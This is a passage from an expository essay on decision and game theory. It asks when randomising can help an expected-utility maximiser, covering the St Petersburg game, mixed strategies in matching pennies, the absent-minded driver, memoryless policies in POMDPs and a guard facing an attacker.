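The coin can still matter if there is a third option. Suppose Brussels scores 0.4 for both food and theatre. She can't compare it with Paris or London, so she could reasonably choose it if only the three cities were on offer. But the toss beats Brussels on both food and theatre. So a mixture can be strictly better than an option that neither of its components beats, even though it is never strictly better than both components.

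Robert Aumann proposed the first expected-utility theory for incomplete preferences in 1962. In Fishburn's account, suitable independence and continuity conditions give a utility function for which A ≻ B implies that A has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. The proof needs only the first implication. If the mixture M were preferred to both A and B, it would have a higher expected utility than both, which is impossible because M's expected utility is an average of theirs.

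Transitivity is also dispensable if a suitable form of betweenness replaces it. Fishburn developed a theory that allows someone to prefer Paris to London, London to Rome and Rome to Paris. In place of a utility for each lottery, it has a number φ(A, B) for each pair, which is positive when she prefers A to B. Swapping the lotteries changes only the sign, so φ(M, M) must be zero. Mixing either lottery averages the numbers, so if M is the mixture pA + (1-p)B, then

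pφ(M, A) + (1-p)φ(M, B) = φ(M, M) = 0.

The two numbers on the left can't both be positive, so she can't prefer M to both A and B.

If a traveller with such a cycle has three equally strong preferences, in Fishburn's sense, then an equal mixture of the three cities is exactly as good to her as each of them. Whichever city she picks, she prefers another one, but she prefers nothing to the mixture. This gives her a reason to roll a die, even though she doesn't rank the roll above Paris, London or Rome. Fishburn thought that a theory of rational choice should allow some cycles, though he acknowledged in 1988 that this was a minority view. He kept reduction, as do all the alternatives to expected utility that he surveys for lotteries with known probabilities.

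### Infinitely many components

So far every lottery has had finitely many components. With infinitely many, the result can fail even for someone who follows the expected-utility formula. One example is a version of Nicholas Bernoulli's game, now usually called the St Petersburg game, with prizes measured in utility instead of dollars. The first prize has a utility of 2 and a probability of ½, the second a utility of 4 and a probability of ¼, and so on without end. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. But every prize has finite utility, so the game is better than any prize it can yield, and the traveller would trade whatever she won for another play.

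Daniel Bernoulli's remedy, the diminishing utility of money, solves the problem for the original dollar prizes but not in general. As long as utility has no upper limit, we can rebuild the game with prizes whose utilities are at least 2, 4, 8, and so on.

The infinite value also breaks betweenness for ordinary two-part mixtures. The traveller prefers playing the game to staying at home, so betweenness requires a fair toss between the two to be worse than the game. But the toss also has infinite expected utility, so the formula ranks it equal to playing the game for certain.

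The result holds again if utility is bounded. When all utilities lie between two fixed limits, every lottery has a finite expected utility. Suppose lottery S has expected utility E and is better than each of its possible outcomes xₙ. Then every difference E - u(xₙ) is positive, and so is their probability-weighted average. But that average equals E minus the expected utility of S, so it must be zero, which is a contradiction. For example, let the prizes have utilities of ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, with the same probabilities as before. The game is then worth ⅔, which is better than the first prize and worse than all the others.

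This proof only requires expected utility to be finite. The result therefore holds even for someone with unbounded utility, as long as the lotteries have finite expected utility, as many with infinitely many outcomes do. If utility is bounded, every lottery has finite expected utility.

The same conclusion follows from strengthening independence. The philosophers Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that people who value the St Petersburg game in this way violate *countable independence*, which extends the axiom to infinitely many replacements made at once. If S is better than each of its outcomes, then

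S = ½S + ¼S + ⅛S + … ≻ ½x₁ + ¼x₂ + ⅛x₃ + … = S.

This is the replacement argument again, but it avoids the problem that replacing one component at a time would never end. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that complete and transitive preferences satisfying this kind of axiom can be represented by bounded utilities, even without continuity. The representation may need a sequence of utilities, with later ones used only to break ties in earlier ones. Boundedness therefore follows from how the agent ranks infinite mixtures and doesn't require a separate assumption about how good things can get.

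The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *The St. Petersburg Paradox* remarks that the game is not strictly a paradox, because nobody has derived a formal contradiction from it. The computer scientist Paul Christiano derives several by adding further assumptions. The first theorem in his *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) does not assume that preferences are complete or transitive, or that the agent has a utility function at all. It assumes an endless list of outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each is worse than an even chance of the next one, with x₀ otherwise. This is what it means for utility to be unbounded, put in terms of preferences. Now take the lottery

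S = ½x₀ + ¼x₁ + ⅛x₂ + …

and replace x₀ with an even chance of x₀ or x₁, x₁ with an even chance of x₀ or x₂, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement. But the total chance of x₀ is still ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, the chance of x₁ is still ¼, and the same goes for the rest. The improved lottery is S, so S is better than itself. The only other assumption is that improving every component improves the mixture.

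The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose the prizes have utilities of 1, -3, 9, -27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, and so on. Their contributions to expected utility are 0.5, -0.75, 1.125, -1.6875, and they keep growing in size. If we group the prizes in pairs from the start, every pair's total contribution is negative, so the lottery is a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than an outcome with utility zero. If we set the first prize aside and pair up the rest, every part is positive, so the same lottery is a mixture of lotteries that are all better than that outcome. Christiano concludes that no preferences of this kind can satisfy even the weak principle that a mixture is better than a given outcome if all its components are better, and worse if they are all worse.

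A third result uses indifference. Suppose each prize exactly offsets the one before, so that the contributions are ½, -½, ½, -½ and so on. If we pair the prizes from the start, each pair is as good as zero, and if mixing equally good lotteries never changes their value, the whole lottery is as good as zero. If we instead set the first prize aside and pair the rest, each pair is again as good as zero, but the first prize is better, so the whole lottery must be better than zero. This contradiction follows from transitivity and the two halves of betweenness, with the half about indifference extended to infinite mixtures.

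Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, but he concedes that someone who really has such preferences may not be able to. For them, he finds it most appealing to stop ranking lotteries altogether and represent uncertainty without probabilities. Several readers of his post preferred a milder remedy, which is to keep unbounded utility but deny that every infinite list of probabilities is a lottery the agent must rank. The essay *Utility need not be bounded* takes this approach, with axioms that admit the St Petersburg game as a special case and exclude the version with alternating signs.

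The remedy is consistent, since a finite mixture of lotteries with finite expected utility also has finite expected utility. Christiano replies that if such an agent thinks outcomes have no upper limit, she should give some probability, however small, to meeting a St Petersburg game. That probability makes the expected utility of everything she might do infinite. To avoid this, she must either be certain that she will never meet such a game, or believe that the chance of a prize always shrinks fast enough to offset its size.

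## Why do game theorists use mixed strategies if no player strictly prefers them?

So far, the traveller's results have depended only on her own choice and on chance. In a game, a player's results also depend on what the other players choose, and game theorists routinely describe players as randomising. The standard example is *matching pennies*, which Zollman presents as a game between two children, Ann and Bob. Each places a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, without seeing the other's choice. Ann wins both coins if they match, and Bob wins both if they differ. Each coin won or lost counts as one unit of utility.

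A *pure strategy* is a choice of one action, here heads or tails, while a *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the coins match, Bob would do better by turning his over, and if they differ, Ann would. Now suppose that Bob shows heads with probability q. Ann's expected utility is then

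q - (1-q) = 2q - 1 from heads, and (1-q) - q = 1 - 2q from tails.

Ann should show heads if q is above ½ and tails if it is below. If q is exactly ½, heads, tails and every mixture of them are worth 0 to her. The same calculation applies to Bob, so they are in equilibrium if each tosses a fair coin. This is the only equilibrium. If Bob's coin were biased, Ann would have one best action and Bob would have one best reply to it, but no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

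Game theorists use mixed strategies mainly because, as Nash proved in 1950, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may use them. But expected-utility maximisers randomise only between options they rank equal, so players who randomise in equilibrium are indifferent between the actions they randomise over.

### An equilibrium without a reason to play it

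Suppose Ann's grandmother promises her two extra coins if both children show heads. Ann now gets 3 in that case instead of 1, while Bob still loses 1. It would be natural to expect Ann to show heads more often, but in equilibrium she doesn't. She is indifferent between heads and tails only if

3q - (1-q) = (1-q) - q,

which gives q = ⅓. Bob's payoffs are the same as before, so he is indifferent only if Ann still shows heads half the time. The bonus therefore changes Bob's probabilities and leaves Ann's alone. Her equilibrium probabilities depend on his payoffs and not on her own.

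Ann seems to have no reason to choose those probabilities. If Bob shows heads a third of the time, then heads, tails and every mixture of the two are worth ⅓ to her. As Zollman puts it, a player who knows that the others are playing their part has no affirmative reason to play hers. Ann could just as well show heads every time. But if she did and Bob knew it, he would always show tails, and they would no longer be in equilibrium. The equilibrium depends on her picking one strategy out of infinitely many that are equally good for her. That strategy is special only because it keeps Bob indifferent, which is not one of her aims.

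### The guaranteed minimum

The original game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In such games, an equilibrium strategy maximizes the expected payoff that a player can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. Ann can guarantee herself an expected payoff of 0 by flipping a fair coin. If she showed heads three-quarters of the time, Bob could reduce her expected payoff to -0.5 by always showing tails.

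Zollman points out that this safety doesn't matter to someone who maximises expected utility. Such a player weighs Bob's actions by how likely she thinks they are. If Ann thinks he will show heads with probability 0.6, then heads is worth 0.2 to her and the coin is worth 0. The 0.2 already includes the chance that heads will turn out badly. (If Bob can predict her strategy but not how the coin lands, his choice depends on hers, which is a different problem.) Someone who ranks her options by their guaranteed minimum does prefer the coin, since heads and tails each guarantee only -1, but she is not maximising expected utility.

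Outside zero-sum games, a player who wants safety may even have a reason to abandon her equilibrium strategy. With her grandmother's bonus, Ann can guarantee herself ⅓ by showing heads a third of the time. Her equilibrium strategy of showing heads half the time also gives her ⅓ if Bob plays his equilibrium strategy, but it gives her 0 if he always shows tails.

### Cards and moods instead of coins

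In some two-person poker games, both players can use pure strategies, although poker seems to require mixed ones because a player who bluffs predictably will lose money. Bellman and Blackwell first wrote about such games in *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing* (1949). In *On Games Involving Bluffing* (1950), they describe their "considerable surprise" at finding them.

In one of their games, each player puts in $1 and receives a hidden card bearing a random number between 0 and 1. The first player either folds, losing his dollar, or bets. If he bets, the second player either folds or matches the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If the bet is $2 and both players care only about their average winnings, their solution is as follows:

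- The first player folds with a card below ¼ and bets with any other.
- The second player folds with a card below ½ and matches with any other.

The first player is bluffing when he bets with a card between ¼ and ½, because he will lose if the second player matches. A third of his bets are bluffs, and the second player can't tell which, even though nobody has tossed a coin. Zollman quotes Bellman and Blackwell's 1949 explanation that one "allows the game, which furnishes a random card, to do the bluffing".

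The cards replace the coin, but they don't give the first player a reason to bluff. With any card below ½, he loses $1 if he folds and an average of $1 if he bets, because betting wins $1 half the time and loses $3 half the time. The second player, however, strictly prefers the action that his strategy prescribes unless his card is exactly ½.

The method also requires hidden information. Zollman describes a simpler version in which the second player's card is face up. Suppose it is 0.6. The first player should bet with every higher card and with a third of the lower ones, and he can use his hidden card to decide when to bluff, for example by bluffing only when it is below 0.2. But the second player must match exactly half of the bets, and since everyone can see his card, he needs a coin or some other private source of chance.

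In matching pennies there are no cards, but the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private differences in payoffs can take their place. Suppose each child gets a small extra payoff for showing heads, perhaps because of a passing mood. Each knows only their own, and thinks the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between -0.1 and 0.2. Let p be the probability that Ann shows heads, as Bob sees it, and q the probability that Bob does, as Ann sees it. Ann shows heads if her extra payoff is above 2 - 4q, and Bob does if his is above 4p - 2. Therefore

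p = [0.2 - (2 - 4q)] / 0.3 and q = [0.2 - (4p - 2)] / 0.3,

so p is about 0.513 and q about 0.489. Ann shows heads whenever her extra payoff is above 0.046, and Bob whenever his is above 0.053.

Neither player randomises, and each strictly prefers the action they choose except in an exact tie, which has probability zero. Yet to each player, the other seems to be tossing a nearly fair coin. If the extra payoffs are a tenth as large, the probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, and they approach ½ as the extra payoffs approach zero. Game theorists call this *purification*, and according to Zollman it works for most games of interest and for many distributions of the private payoffs.

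Purification explains why someone watching many such games might see the equilibrium frequencies, but it does not show that anybody should randomise. Ann shows heads because she is in the mood for it, not because she wants to keep Bob guessing. Zollman therefore thinks the result helps people who use mixed strategies to model behaviour but is bad news for those who want to recommend them.

### Mixed strategies as beliefs

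In Harsanyi's version of the game, Ann's mixed strategy describes Bob's uncertainty about what she will do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, interpret mixed strategies in general this way. Each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities are the other players' *conjectures* about what it is. When game theorists write that Ann shows heads with probability ½, they mean that Bob is unsure what she will do, even though Ann herself may know.

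Their theorem for two players says that if each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other maximises expected utility, and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Bob thinks that Ann might show heads. He knows her payoffs and what she expects him to do, and he knows that she will choose a best reply to that expectation. Heads must therefore be one of her best replies. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other might take, which is what an equilibrium requires.

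With three or more players, two of them might have different conjectures about the third. To rule this out, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. They also assume that the conjectures are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

This interpretation makes the effect of the grandmother's bonus less odd. Ann's probability of ½ is Bob's belief about what she will do, and it depends on his payoffs because it is the belief that leaves him indifferent between heads and tails. Players also need no reason to randomise, because they don't have to. For expected-utility maximisers, this seems the best of the four answers, since it does not require them to follow probabilities they have no reason to follow.

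However, an equilibrium in conjectures does not determine what Ann will do or should do. Even when the children's conjectures are in equilibrium, both may show heads, and Bob will then wish he had shown tails. The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's conjectures, without explaining how they came to know them.

### Players who dislike mixtures

If players maximise expected utility, the equilibrium probabilities are the same whether Ann tosses a coin or Bob is merely unsure what she will do. This may not hold if the players violate independence. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, considers a game in which one player wins an amount a from the other if both choose their first action, wins b if both choose their second, and wins nothing otherwise. If a and b differ and at least one player strictly dislikes mixtures, the game has no Nash equilibrium, even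 in mixed strategies.

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Ann wins $2 from Bob if both choose heads and $1 if both choose tails. Bob cares only about his average loss. Ann scores a lottery by adding the square of her chance of winning at least $1 to the square of her chance of winning $2, so a sure $1 scores 1 and a sure $2 scores 2. If Bob chooses heads with probability q, heads scores 2q² for Ann and tails scores (1-q)². Both score 0.343 when q is about 0.414. If Ann tossed a fair coin to choose between them, she would have a 20.7% chance of $2 and a 29.3% chance of $1, which scores only 0.293.

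Ann will therefore not toss a coin even when she is indifferent between heads and tails, so in any Nash equilibrium she would have to play a pure strategy. Bob's best reply would also be pure, and Ann would then want to switch.

Crawford's remedy is an *equilibrium in beliefs*. Each player assigns positive probability only to strategies that are best for the other player, given that player's own belief. In the example, Ann believes that Bob will show heads with probability 0.414, and Bob believes that Ann will do so with probability ⅓. Both actions are then best for each player, and Ann picks one without randomizing. Crawford sees no reason why Ann must be as uncertain about her own choice as Bob is.

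He proves that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in beliefs as long as small changes in probability never make a player's ranking jump. If no player ever ranks a mixture below both of its components, as in expected-utility theory, equilibria in beliefs are the same as Nash equilibria. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* extends Aumann and Brandenburger's result to a large class of preferences that don't fit expected utility.

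The strange effect of payoffs on probabilities also occurs among players who dislike mixtures. Crawford shows that a small change in one of Ann's own payoffs doesn't change Bob's belief about her, as long as the same actions remain in use. If both players strictly like mixtures, such a change can affect her own probabilities as well as Bob's.

Ordinary matching pennies keeps its Nash equilibrium even if both players dislike mixtures. When Bob tosses a fair coin, Ann has an even chance of winning whatever she does. Tossing her own coin gives her the same lottery as showing heads or tails, so her dislike of mixtures gives her no reason to avoid it. Crawford thinks that games whose equilibrium survives in this way are extremely rare.

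His argument assumes reduction. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, drop that assumption but keep the assumption that improving one branch of a two-stage lottery improves the whole. The result then depends on the order in which players picture the two random choices. If Ann imagines her own coin landing first, each branch is one of her actions played against Bob's strategy. When those branches are equally good, the toss is as good as either, and an equilibrium always exists if both players think this way. If she imagines Bob's coin landing first, every branch contains her own coin toss, and she may like or dislike the risk it adds. Dekel and colleagues give an example of this kind with no equilibrium.

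*Cumulative prospect theory*, a rival to expected utility in which people can give too much weight to small chances, also allows a player to like some mixtures and dislike others. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, distinguish four kinds of equilibrium for such players. In two of them, a player may set the probabilities on a device that then acts for her without further input from her.

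| Each player chooses | The other players | Does every finite game have one? |
|---|---|---|
| an action | know the action | no |
| an action | have beliefs about the action | yes |
| a setting for the device | know the setting | no |
| a setting for the device | have beliefs about the setting | yes |

Matching pennies shows that the answer in the first row is no. The answer in the third row is also no, because a player may be indifferent between two settings but dislike mixing them, just as Crawford's players may dislike mixing two actions. In both cases, letting the other players be uncertain restores an equilibrium.

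### Players who like mixtures

Players who never rank a mixture below both of its components don't have this problem. Crawford notes that von Neumann's 1928 theorem about zero-sum games assumed no more than this. Such players can also have equilibria in which they strictly prefer to randomise. Lucia (2024), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of Decision-Making Under Risk*, studies these equilibria in a chapter written with Marco Loseto. In their model, each player has several utility functions, perhaps because the player is unsure how much they mind risk, and judges each option by the lowest value any of these functions gives it.

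In Loseto and Lucia's example, two players win money only if they make the same choice. If both choose the first option, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose the second, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. Each player has the same two utility functions, which differ in how quickly extra money loses its value. In one equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite about 60% of the time. Working through the example with Loseto and Lucia's utility functions gives these values for Ann:

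| Ann's strategy | First utility function | Second utility function | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Second option | 0.649 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| First option 60% of the time | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.623 |

Under either utility function alone, the mixture's value is an average of the two options' values, as expected-utility theory requires. But the first option does badly under one function and the second does badly under the other, so mixing them raises the lower value. If Bob plays his part, Ann is no longer indifferent and strictly prefers to play hers, provided that she can commit to the result.

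Loseto and Lucia call a mixed equilibrium *strict* when both players strictly prefer to randomise, *partially strict* when only one does, and *weak* when neither does. Their example has one strict equilibrium, four partially strict, four weak and two pure. Expected-utility maximisers would have only three equilibria in the same game. Loseto and Lucia favour the strict equilibrium because, in each of the other mixed equilibria, at least one player could switch to a strategy that is just as good under one of her utility functions and better under the other. This is not a reason to prefer the strict equilibrium to either of the pure ones.

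Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium as long as both players prefer winning to losing. If Bob tosses a fair coin, heads and tails each give Ann an even chance of winning. They are therefore equally good under all of her utility functions, so mixing them can't raise the lowest value.

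## When can an expected-utility maximiser gain by randomising?

An expected-utility maximiser sometimes strictly prefers to toss a coin. This doesn't contradict the result, which compares a mixture of two lotteries with the lotteries themselves. The act of tossing a coin may lead to a lottery other than that mixture.

Suppose act a would give the agent lottery A and act b would give her lottery B. She tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p, then does a on heads and b on tails. The *fixed-outcomes condition* holds if doing each act because of the toss has the same results as simply doing it. In that case, the toss gives her pA + (1-p)B, which can't be better than both A and B. A toss can be strictly best only if the condition fails and tossing gives her a lottery that is not a mixture of the ones she could have had without it.

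Even when the condition fails, randomising may not help, because the new lottery may be worse. The traveller who had to pack before a coin toss decided her city faced a lottery that was not a mixture of her two well-packed weeks, and she disliked it. In each case below, the new lottery is better for a different reason.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He lives off the second highway exit, and getting home has a utility of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a utility of 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night in a motel, with a utility of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He also can't leave himself a note.

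Without a coin he has two plans. If he always exits, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he never exits, he gets 1. Neither plan takes him home, because getting home requires acting differently at two exits he can't tell apart.

Now suppose he tosses a coin at every exit he reaches and leaves with probability x. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability (1-x)x. He reaches the motel with probability (1-x)². His expected utility is therefore

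4x(1-x) + (1-x)² = 1 + 2x - 3x².

The slope of this expression is 2 - 6x. It is zero at x = ⅓, where the expression equals 1 + ⅔ - ⅓ = 4/3.

| Chance of leaving at each exit | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 5/4 |
| ⅔ | ⅔ | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To mix his two plans, he would toss a coin once in the bar and then either always exit or never exit. He would end up in the disastrous area or at the motel, so the mixture is worth at most 1. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him some chance of getting home, which neither plan does. Zollman therefore calls the case "a victory for randomization but not really for 'mixing'".

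The coin doesn't always help, even here. If home were worth h instead of 4, the expected utility would be 1 + (h-2)x - (h-1)x², which rises above 1 only if h is greater than 2. For smaller values of h, the risk of leaving too early outweighs the chance of getting home.

Most kinds of forgetting don't make randomising worthwhile. Piccione and Rubinstein reserve the word *absentmindedness* for the driver's kind, in which someone can face the same decision twice in one journey without knowing it. They prove, following a 1957 result by Isbell, that without absentmindedness some plan with no randomising is at least as good as every plan with it. If a decision can come up only once, its probabilities enter the expected utility only once, and the agent loses nothing by putting all the probability on the best action. The x² appears because the driver uses the same x twice. Wherever there is absentmindedness,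 some assignment of utilities makes randomising strictly better. One such assignment gives a utility of 1 to a path that requires different actions at indistinguishable points and 0 to every other path.

Instead of a forgetful driver, the decision maker can be an organisation whose members share the same aims but act at different times, as in Isbell's interpretation. If head office must send them all the same instruction, it may do better by telling each one to toss a coin.

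### Second thoughts at the exit

Once he is on the road, the driver has a reason to abandon his plan. Suppose he cannot randomise and has chosen the better plan, which is never to exit. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would therefore be worth ½(0) + ½(4) = 2, which is more than the payoff from continuing to the motel. But if his plan were to exit, he would know that he was at the first exit, because he would never reach the second, and he should then continue.

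Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. Under the best plan, the driver leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit, so he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. At any exit, he might therefore assign a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. Suppose he now picks a new exit probability to use from here on. Given that belief, the best choice is 2/3, which seems to be worth 9/5, compared with 8/5 for staying with 1/3. But he would reason the same way at both exits, and the table above shows that a driver who leaves with probability 2/3 throughout gets only 1. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to leave with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, which is also less than the original plan is worth.

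Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that at an exit the driver controls only what he does there, and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to leave the other exit with probability ⅓, then leaving now is worth ⅖(4) = 8/5. Continuing is worth ⅗(2) + ⅖(1), which is also 8/5, so he is indifferent and can keep to his plan.

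This rescues the plan, but it leaves the driver, like Ann in matching pennies, with no reason when he acts to use the probabilities the plan requires. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that if every action is equally good for the driver now, he should expect to be equally indifferent at the other exit, and it is unclear why he should be confident of leaving there with probability exactly ⅓. Schwarz also objects that the solution doesn't assign a value to using other coins, so it can't guide a driver who has only a fair one.

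Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* goes further and treats the driver as two agents, neither of whom controls the other. If they behave alike, they also exit with probability ⅓. But Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), points out that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Since either may be called on first, their average payoff is 2. The driver can't follow this plan because he doesn't know which agent he is.

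Schwarz traces the problem to the driver's beliefs. In the bar he valued the best plan at 4/3, but at an exit he values it at 8/5, although he knew all along that he would reach one. The same question arises in the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, in which a coin toss decides whether Beauty wakes once or twice, with no memory of an earlier waking. *Thirders* count each possible waking equally, so they hold that when she wakes, the probability that she wakes only once is ⅓. *Halfers* keep it at ½. The driver's ⅗ is a thirder's belief. Schwarz shows that if the driver reasons as a halfer, and assumes that he makes the same choice at any other exit, he gets the same formula as in the bar, with the same best probability of ⅓ and the same value of 4/3.

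Halfing has its own drawback, however. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that a fair coin toss determines whether someone faces a decision once or twice. Each time, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if she faces the decision only once and loses $1 if she faces it twice. A halfer thinks the two cases are equally likely, so she accepts every time. This gives her an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2.

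In a later article, *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz finds that the answer depends on whether we accept halfing or thirding, and on which of two theories we use to judge an act's prospects. Each of the four combinations gives a different solution. After reading their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were "still confused" about the resolution, but they regard committing to the best plan from the bar as obviously right if the driver can manage it. The dispute is about whether he can stick to the plan, not whether a coin improves it.

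### Too little memory

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, argues that the driver's predicament is common, because every real agent has to deal with far more information than its finite memory can hold. Icard also defends randomising on the simpler ground that someone who has run out of time to think should take the best option found so far, even if it involves tossing a coin. That reason applies to people who have not worked out their expected utilities, whereas the argument from memory applies even to an agent who can calculate everything in advance without effort.

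In one of his examples, a motorist will pass 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each sign there is a 0.1 chance that a patrol officer is hiding, and a ticket would lower her utility by 20 units, so driving through lowers it by 2 on average. Stopping wears out the car, and the damage compounds, so K stops lower her utility by 1.1^K units. If there were only one sign, she should stop, because she would lose 1.1 units instead of an average of 2.

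With 35 signs, the best plan is to stop at 32 and drive through any three, which costs about 27.1 in total. She must remember what she has done to follow this plan. If she can't, her only fixed policies are always stopping, which costs 28.1, and never stopping, which costs 70. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4. Most of the best plan's benefit comes from skipping a few signs, and without a memory she can do that only by randomising.

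Icard's other main example, from work by Hellman and Cover in 1970, concerns learning. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with each equally likely, and an agent watches the tosses and guesses which rate is correct. Its memory has only two states, one for each guess. The best fixed rule is to start by guessing 99% and switch permanently to 90% at the first tails. This works for a while, but even a 99% coin eventually lands tails, so the agent is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and hardly more than half the time after 500.

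The agent does better if it can switch back to its earlier guess. Suppose that whenever it is guessing 90% and sees heads, it returns to guessing 99% with a probability of about 0.03. After the first few dozen tosses, it is right about 77% of the time, however many tosses follow. A mixture of fixed rules could not achieve this, because by the 500th toss every fixed rule that fits into two states does little better than chance, and choosing one at random only averages their results.

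In these examples, randomising makes up for missing memory. The motorist would rather have a count of her stops, and the learner would rather have enough memory to count tails.

### Random policies in sequential decisions

Engineers and computer scientists study the same question for agents that act repeatedly. In a *Markov decision process*, the agent sees the current state of its environment and chooses an action, which earns a reward and affects the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is *memoryless* if it uses only the agent's current observation. If the agent can see the whole state, there is always an optimal policy that is memoryless and does not randomise.

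*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) explains this with a picture like Marschak's triangle. A policy's expected reward depends on how often it leads to each action in each state. In a fully observed problem, the possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the policies without randomness are its corners. Expected reward rises steadily in one direction across the solid, so some corner is at least as good as every other point.

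In a *partially observable* process, different states can look the same to the agent. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain why an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done still loses nothing by avoiding randomness. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn, such an agent can replace all the coin tosses it would make along the way with a single random draw of a complete plan at the start. That draw is a mixture of plans, and some plan in it must be at least as good as the mixture.

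The argument fails if the agent must also be memoryless. For example, suppose a robot moves between two rooms that its sensors can't tell apart. It earns 1 whenever it changes rooms and loses 1 whenever it drives into an outer wall, so it should go east from the west room and west from the east room. If it always goes east, it changes rooms at most once and then loses 1 at every step. If it chooses its direction by tossing a fair coin at each step, it averages 0 per step.

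The coin is strictly better than either fixed policy, but alternating between east and west is better still. After at most one collision, the robot earns 1 at every step. To alternate, it only needs a memory of its last move or a clock that shows whether the current step is odd or even.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, study policies that repeat on such a cycle. In one of their problems, an agent moves along an endless row of cells, some of which look the same to it. A correct action earns 1, while a wrong one loses 1 and sends the agent back to the start. If rewards are discounted by a tenth at each step, perfect play is worth 10 and the best fixed memoryless policy is worth 4.02. A cycle of three steps raises this to 7.48 and a cycle of nine to 9.61, without any randomness. Longer cycles are not always better, since the best cycle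 of four steps is worth 6.18.

Where randomising does help, the agent needs it only at some observations. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that a memoryless agent can act deterministically, without losing expected reward, at every observation that can come from only one state. The robot would not need to flip its coin in a third room with a window, because it could identify that room by the window.

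It is less clear how often the advantage matters in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that researchers have reported better results from memoryless policies that randomise in several settings, but that experiments by Cohen and Parmentier in 2023 cast doubt on how general this is. It also cites a 2008 proof by Yu and Bertsekas that deterministic policies can get arbitrarily close to optimal performance if they can use enough recent history.

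### When an opponent knows the schedule

Randomising can also help an agent with a perfect memory, if someone else responds to how she chooses. Suppose a guard has to protect two equally valuable sites, north and south, but can be at only one of them. An attacker studies her schedule and then strikes one site. The guard loses 1 if that site is unguarded and nothing if she is there.

If a defender always guards the same side, north or south, her attacker strikes the other and she loses 1. Suppose she guards the north with probability g, and he knows g but not where she will be tonight. Her expected loss is g if he strikes the south and 1-g if he strikes the north. He chooses whichever is worse for her, so she should toss a fair coin, which reduces her expected loss to ½.

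If the outcomes of the two schedules stayed fixed, she would lose 1 for certain by mixing them, since she loses 1 under each. The same would happen if the attacker could see the coin land. When the coin is secret, the fixed-outcomes condition fails, because guarding the north no longer guarantees a strike on the south. If the attacker chose his target without regard to her probabilities, as Bob does in matching pennies, the condition would hold and the coin would be no better than guarding the likelier target.

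Unlike a player in an ordinary mixed equilibrium, the guard has a reason to choose particular probabilities. Suppose the north is worth 3 and the south 1. Her best fixed schedule is to always guard the north, in which case she loses 1. If she guards the north with probability ¾, she loses ¾ on average whichever site is struck, and with any other probability she loses more.

However, she has to be able to commit to following the coin. If she expects the attacker to choose the north, then on the night she would rather be there for certain than follow the coin. But if he knew she would do that, he would go south.

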